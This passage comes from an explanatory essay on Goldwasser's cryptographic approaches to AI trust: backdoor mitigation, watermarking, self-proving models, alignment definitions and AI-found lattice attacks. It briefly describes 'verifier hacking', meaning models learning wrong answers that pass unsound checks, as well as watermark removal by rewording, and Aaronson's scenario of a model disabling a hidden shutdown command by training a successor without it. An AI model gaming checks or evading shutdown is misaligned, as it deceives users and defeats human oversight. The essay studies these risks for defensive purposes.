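The subtraction trick fails for linear rules on real numbers, because real numbers do not wrap around as remainders do, so one of the two questions may fall outside the range on which the model is accurate. The defender instead picks two random points on a straight line with x, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. Because the rule is linear, its values at the two points determine its value at x. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

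Learning such a rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples, where n is the number of input variables. The mitigation needs no examples, and the number of times it queries the model does not depend on n. However, extending a line to a distant point magnifies small errors, so to get an answer within δ of the ideal one, the defender needs a model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). With 100 variables, the model must be 2,000 times as precise as the answer. The trainer can still steer the answer within the margin δ. A refined version removes any systematic bias if the noise in the true data is harmless, but it needs some labelled examples.

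The same method works for a polynomial of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line. The errors can now grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, which soon becomes enormous as d increases.

These results cover almost none of the tasks people use neural networks for. No method of this kind can work for all rules. If the right answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them does not help with the rest, and the defender might as well collect new data. Goldwasser and her co-authors called their evidence preliminary and asked whether common real-world data have a structure that mitigation could use. They also suggested examining a model's weights, which none of their methods use.

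Vaikuntanathan has since pointed to one possible source of structure in language models. Other researchers found that a model's probabilities for what follows one passage are close to a weighted combination of its probabilities for what follows unrelated passages, even nonsense. This resembles the linear example, in which the answers to random questions determine the answer to a chosen one. He presented the idea under a heading with a question mark, and it is not yet a defence.

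Mitigation has one practical advantage over the proofs of correct training that Goldwasser recommended to OpenAI because it requires access to the model but not the trainer's cooperation.

### Mitigation against detection

Mitigation may also be possible where detection is not, even if the trainer is honest and the attack comes from a user's input. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defender. A detector must, with high probability, flag any input the model would answer wrongly. A mitigator may instead work out a new answer, and fails only if that answer is wrong and unflagged. Both must flag few ordinary inputs and use far fewer examples than the original training did.

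For classification, mitigation and detection are equivalent. A defender who can mitigate can also detect, by comparing the new label with the model's label. Only one label is correct, so if the new label is right and the model's label differs, the model was wrong. This reasoning fails for a model that generates text, because two different answers to the same question may both be good.

Gluch and Goldwasser then constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its inputs come in levels of difficulty. A model needs about k training examples to answer an input at level k, and the correct answer is an input about √k levels higher. An attacker can therefore feed the model's answers back to it until they reach a level too hard for the model. Encryption hides the level, so a detector cannot distinguish the attacker's input from an ordinary one, even with many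 more examples than the trainer had. A mitigator only has to carry the input √k levels further, and about √k fresh examples are enough to do that.

The proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions, including an advanced form of homomorphic encryption, and nobody would want to perform the task for its own sake. It shows that one of the two defences can be possible where the other is not, but not that this happens for language models. Gluch went further in *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?* and described the result as a rule of thumb for how to allocate computing power at the time of use when safety is the goal. Experiments only partly support this. In a revision of their paper, Gluch and Goldwasser cited tests in which language models resisted many attacks better when they had more time to reason, but also a 2022 study of image classifiers in which defences that did extra computation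 on each input were no better than simpler ones.

### Tracing models and text

A company can also use a backdoor honestly, by hiding keyed behaviour in its own model and later using the key to show that a competitor's model is a copy. Yossi Adi and colleagues proposed such watermarks in 2018, the same year Goldwasser listed tracing stolen data and models among her challenges for cryptographers. The proposal conflicts with her later work on mitigation. Where her theorem for rules on bits applies, the cleaned model keeps no trace of the supplied model, so a thief could use the same procedure to remove the watermark.

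Goldwasser continued to address tracing after she dropped it from her main list. In her University of Toronto lecture *Constructing and deConstructing Trust* (2024), she proposed verifying "data sources" as well as models. In 2026, she and Vaikuntanathan devoted two early lectures of their MIT course to watermarks, including those in text produced by language models.

A watermark in text can be invisible to anyone without the secret key because language models choose their words partly at random. When two words are equally likely, for example, the program normally picks one at random. To add a watermark, it instead applies a pseudorandom function to the key and the preceding words, and uses the resulting bit to choose. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell this bit from a random one, so the text looks the same and is just as good. The scheme must handle repeated words carefully,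 since the same preceding words would produce the same bit again.

Anyone with the key can recompute the bits and compare them with the words in the text. Across 40 such choices, watermarked text matches every time, while other text matches about 20 times and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching all 40. The mark can survive some editing. If editing makes 10 of the matches random, about 35 of the 40 choices will still match, and unmarked text has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing that well. The method fails where the model has no real choice of words, as when it recites a famous poem.

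Heavier editing defeats this simple scheme because each changed word also spoils the bits computed from it. The course therefore covers pseudorandom codes, sequences that look random without the key but that the key holder can recognise even after many errors. Vaikuntanathan says it is still an open problem whether any watermark can be impossible to remove. Someone who wants to remove one can ask another model to reword the text, without having to detect the mark first.

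## Proofs for single answers, alignment and shaken assumptions, 2024 to 2026

A model that is right 99% of the time is wrong about one patient in a hundred, and patients can't tell from that figure whether they are the one. Goldwasser raised this problem in her 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford. Suppose someone gives a model their medical record and it predicts that they have five years to live. They want to know whether this is accurate without waiting five years. PAC verification can't help, because it only limits how many answers are wrong overall. Mitigation gives reliable individual answers, but only for a few simple kinds of rule.

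In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training what they call self-proving models, which give a proof with each answer.

### The verifier and the model

The proof goes to a verifier, here an ordinary program that people write by hand and analyse mathematically. The verifier receives the question x and the model's answer y, may query the model further, and then accepts or rejects y. This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier queries a stronger, untrusted prover. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

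The verifier V must be sound. For every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover P,

Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s,

where s is a small number. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code. The user can make s smaller by repeating the check with fresh random questions. If a wrong answer passes one check half the time, it passes twenty independent checks less than once in a million attempts.

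A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so there must also be an honest prover whose correct answers the verifier always accepts. Nobody can expect a trained model to match that prover on every question, so Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β when the question is drawn from the usual distribution. Such a model is therefore right with probability at least β − s.

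Soundness holds for every question, including rare ones and ones an attacker has chosen, while the model's success rate applies only to typical questions. When the model fails, the user is left without a proof or, very rarely, with a convincing proof of something false.

The verifier also has to do less work than finding the answer would take, because otherwise the user could find it without the model. Complexity theorists proved around 1990 that an efficient interactive verifier exists for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, which covers a huge range of problems.

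### The greatest common divisor

The researchers tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model gives this answer together with two coefficients, −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that

- 6 divides both 84 and 30, and
- (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = −84 + 90 = 6.

The first check shows that 6 is a common divisor. The second shows that none is larger, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide −84 + 90 = 6. If the model answered 3, the second check would fail with any coefficients, since every combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. If it answered 12, the first check would fail. This verifier needs no further questions and never accepts a wrong answer, so here s = 0.

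François Charton had already shown that a small language model can learn to give the right divisor. Amit and colleagues trained one to give the coefficients as well. In the slides for a lecture to Goldwasser's MIT course, Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, gave these results:

| Training examples | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
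| Answers and coefficients | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, coefficients and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Goldwasser quoted roughly the same figures at Oxford. The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Dividing 84 by 30 leaves 24, and dividing 30 by 24 leaves 6, which divides 24 exactly. Working backwards, 6 = 30 − 24 = 30 − (84 − 2 × 30), which gives the coefficients 3 for 30 and −1 for 84. A model that produces the coefficients in one go has to do all of this implicitly.

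With the simpler training, the verifier rejected about 40% of answers, and nearly all of those were correct, so a rejection was very weak evidence that an answer was wrong. With training that included intermediate steps, it rejected only 3.3%, and somewhat under half of those were wrong.

Success also depended on the number base of the inputs, particularly on how many different primes divide it. Charton had found that models learn early to predict products of the base's divisors, which suggests that they exploit regularities in the notation. Users cannot tell from a benchmark score whether a model uses such shortcuts or a method that always works, but they do not need to know this when they have a sound verifier.

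The experiment demonstrates the idea on a problem that needs no AI. Euclid's algorithm is fast and already produces the coefficients.

### Two ways to train

The table's results come from transcript learning, in which a model learns to imitate the prover's side of complete exchanges that ended with the verifier accepting. The examples can come from an honest prover if one is fast enough to run. Otherwise, they can sometimes be made by working backwards and choosing the proof first. For instance, it is hard to factor p − 1 for a large prime p, but easy to multiply some small primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. After a few attempts, this gives a prime p along with the factors of p − 1.

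Amit and colleagues proved that transcript learning succeeds under certain conditions. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to (C/ε)², where C is the length of the prover's side of the exchange and ε is the failure rate the user will tolerate, so proofs twice as long need four times as many examples. Goldwasser called this dependence on length the most interesting part of the theorem. One condition is that training has no false peaks where it could get stuck, and neural networks do not generally meet it.

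The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no examples of proofs. The model attempts an answer and a proof, and training makes that attempt more likely if the verifier accepts it. The model learns nothing from rejected attempts, so it must already succeed occasionally. The researchers suggest starting with transcript learning and then switching to this method. They proved that each update moves the model, on average, in the direction that most increases its success rate, but not that training ends with a good model.

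A model trained for one verifier may not satisfy another. Paradise lists as an open question whether a single model could learn to prove its answers to any verifier in a large class.

### Verifiable rewards and machine-checked mathematics

A similar method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), has become a standard way to train language models. It rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its output, for example because a program passes its tests. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) links RLVR to substantial progress in mathematics and programming. Amit and colleagues describe it as an implementation of their method with one addition, a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Paradise dates RLVR to November 2024, when Nathan Lambert and colleagues used it to train the model Tülu 3, six months after the paper by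 Amit and colleagues. Paradise was a little more cautious about the connection and headed that part of his outline "RLVF adoption (sort of)".

The caution is justified, because RLVR usually lacks the guarantee that Goldwasser wanted. During training, a program can compare the model's answer with a known solution, but a user with a new question has no such solution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that most earlier work on provers and verifiers in machine learning used the verifier as a training tool, whereas a self-proving model has to satisfy it every time someone uses the model.

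Many of the checks used in training are also unsound. Paradise told the MIT students that verifiers "have rarely been provably sound", and he listed "verifier hacking" as the pessimistic outcome of training against a check that is only sound on average. A model rewarded by such a check may learn to give wrong answers that pass it.

Formal mathematics comes closest to the original proposal. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a small fixed program checks every step and accepts only valid ones. Amit and colleagues point out that earlier models trained to write Lean proofs fit their definition.

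In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published new mathematical results that an internal version of its Claude model had found about lattices. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that Lean had checked the proofs. Cryptographers therefore did not have to trust Claude's reasoning or check it for errors themselves. They still had to decide whether the formal statements captured the right problems and what the theorems meant for cryptographic systems in use, which Lean cannot check.

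### "Correct" and "aligned"

Goldwasser told her Oxford audience that correctness is well defined in mathematics but that she did not know how to define it for natural language. She mentioned that a verifier could look for contradictions with a database of accepted facts, but she did not pursue the question.

This excludes the example she began with. Nobody can write a program that checks, from a medical record, whether a patient will live for five years. The answer depends on events that have not happened yet, and a good prediction might only be a probability. Amit and colleagues extended their definition to questions that have several correct answers or need only a close one, but someone still has to specify exactly which answers are acceptable. A self-proving model could at most show the patient that a calculation within the prediction was correct.

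Dash, Clavier and colleagues note in *Soft-SVeRL* that a single request often contains several requirements and that a program can check only some of them. They used a language model to score the rest against a checklist. Such a verifier applies to far more tasks than a program does, but nobody has proved it sound. Goldwasser said that using a machine learning model as the verifier is "like turtles all the way", because that model would itself need a verifier.

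Goldwasser found that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also lacked a shared definition. She wanted to work on the problem, but any definition she invented might not match anyone else's.

An impossibility proof can use a narrower definition, because it only needs some outputs to count as harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which Goldwasser co-authored, showed under standard cryptographic assumptions that outside filters with less computing power than the model cannot make it safe on their own.

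Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, came to alignment from the same tradition but expects less from a general method. He spent two years at OpenAI looking for ways that theory could help. Progress in the field has been almost entirely experimental, and in *Theory and AI Alignment* Aaronson explains the fear that methods which merely work in tests will fail against an AI much more capable than people. After several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists should do about this, so he offered "a collection of vignettes" about separate problems where theory had helped or might help.

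One proposal uses a backdoor as a safety measure. A developer could hide a shutdown command in a model so well that the model itself could not find it. Aaronson pointed out that the model might still disable the command without finding it, for example by training a successor that lacks it. Goldwasser's work on mitigation also relies on the fact that a backdoor can be disabled without being found. Aaronson had cited her 2022 backdoor paper for its results on hiding backdoors in certain classes of model, but he also said that other researchers had found technical issues in it and that it needed further work.

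He was also interested in interactive proofs, because a person who wants the truth from a much more capable AI is like a weak verifier. But the theorems apply only to claims stated mathematically, and he asked how anyone would state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suggested that stating that mathematically might be 90% of the problem.

Goldwasser's recipe worked for secrecy partly because the goal was narrow and did not depend on the message's content. She and Aaronson agree that nobody has found a comparably narrow goal that covers most of what people mean by alignment.

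### New attacks on lattices

The proofs about encryption depend on assumptions, and in late 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in some of those assumptions. In March 2025 Goldwasser had said that every known algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving equations that contain small errors, takes exponential time even on a quantum computer. She added that some genius might find a fast one tomorrow.

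The results Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 include a much faster quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. Plain LWE uses fresh random coefficients in every equation, while the structured versions derive many equations from one list of coefficients, for example by shifting it along. A key that would need a million numbers may then need only a thousand. This pattern saves space and time but can also help an attacker.

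The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. A typical quasi-polynomial function is n^(log₂ n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. When n is 1,024, it equals 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for 2ⁿ. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps are far beyond any computer, so such an algorithm can completely change the theory without putting encrypted messages at risk.

Experts who assessed the attack agreed there was no immediate danger. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to those standards. NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in the standards.

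In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) also saw no immediate threat, but thought it was fair to be less confident in structured lattices over the long term. He recommended building systems that can switch between kinds of cryptography, including methods based on hash functions. These functions turn data into short fingerprints and have less structure for an attacker to exploit. Ben-Sasson runs StarkWare and helped invent a hash-based proof system, so he has a stake in this advice, much as Goldwasser has a stake in homomorphic encryption through Duality.

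Other discoveries concern cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

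### Confidence through scrutiny

Goldwasser responded in Fortune on 4 December, after the government's warning but before the joint statement. She argued that the foundations of digital security were not crumbling. The new lattice attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions", did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptography, and did not affect unstructured lattices. She wrote that people should welcome such discoveries because confidence must rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt, "not on the absence of attacks". She recommended choosing key sizes that allow for further improvements by AI.

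How much confidence we can place in a system this way depends on how good the scrutiny was. Experts had studied structured lattices for years without finding the algorithm that Claude found, so those years of failed attacks were weaker evidence than they had seemed. An assumption that withstands similar attempts by AI systems will have passed a harder test.

Goldwasser supported coordination between AI companies, governments and cryptographers over when to disclose dangerous findings, but opposed slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. But as long as the companies withhold their methods, most cryptographers can't examine the weaknesses or look for related ones.

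### What would fall with learning with errors

A fast algorithm for plain LWE would affect Goldwasser's results on AI very unevenly:

| Result | Hardness assumption | If LWE were easy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of data during encrypted training | LWE | Fails |
| A task where mitigation is possible but detection is not | Several, including for advanced homomorphic encryption | Loses its main basis |
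| Backdoors that testing cannot find | Secure digital signatures | Stands if other signatures remain secure |
| Checking a model's accuracy | None | Stands |
| The classifier that may refuse | None | Stands |
| Removing backdoors for certain rules | None | Stands |
| Proofs for single answers | None | Stands |

Goldwasser told her Oxford audience that her work on verification borrowed the idea of interactive proofs from cryptography but used no hard problems.

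Encrypted training is the most exposed part, and the one researchers have taken furthest in practice. Someone who copied the hospitals' ciphertexts today could decrypt them whenever a fast algorithm appeared, and a person's genome remains sensitive for life. Encrypted training may also be at risk sooner than the table indicates, because practical homomorphic encryption generally uses structured lattices to save time. The published attack covers only certain problems about such lattices, so this earlier risk depends heavily on whether researchers can extend the attack to the problems these schemes use.

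Checking a model's accuracy would remain sound but could become less useful. In the protocol for rules with a few large Fourier coefficients, the buyer needs the company's help because learning such rules from random examples alone seems hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for that task, which includes LWE with q = 2, buyers could train the model themselves.
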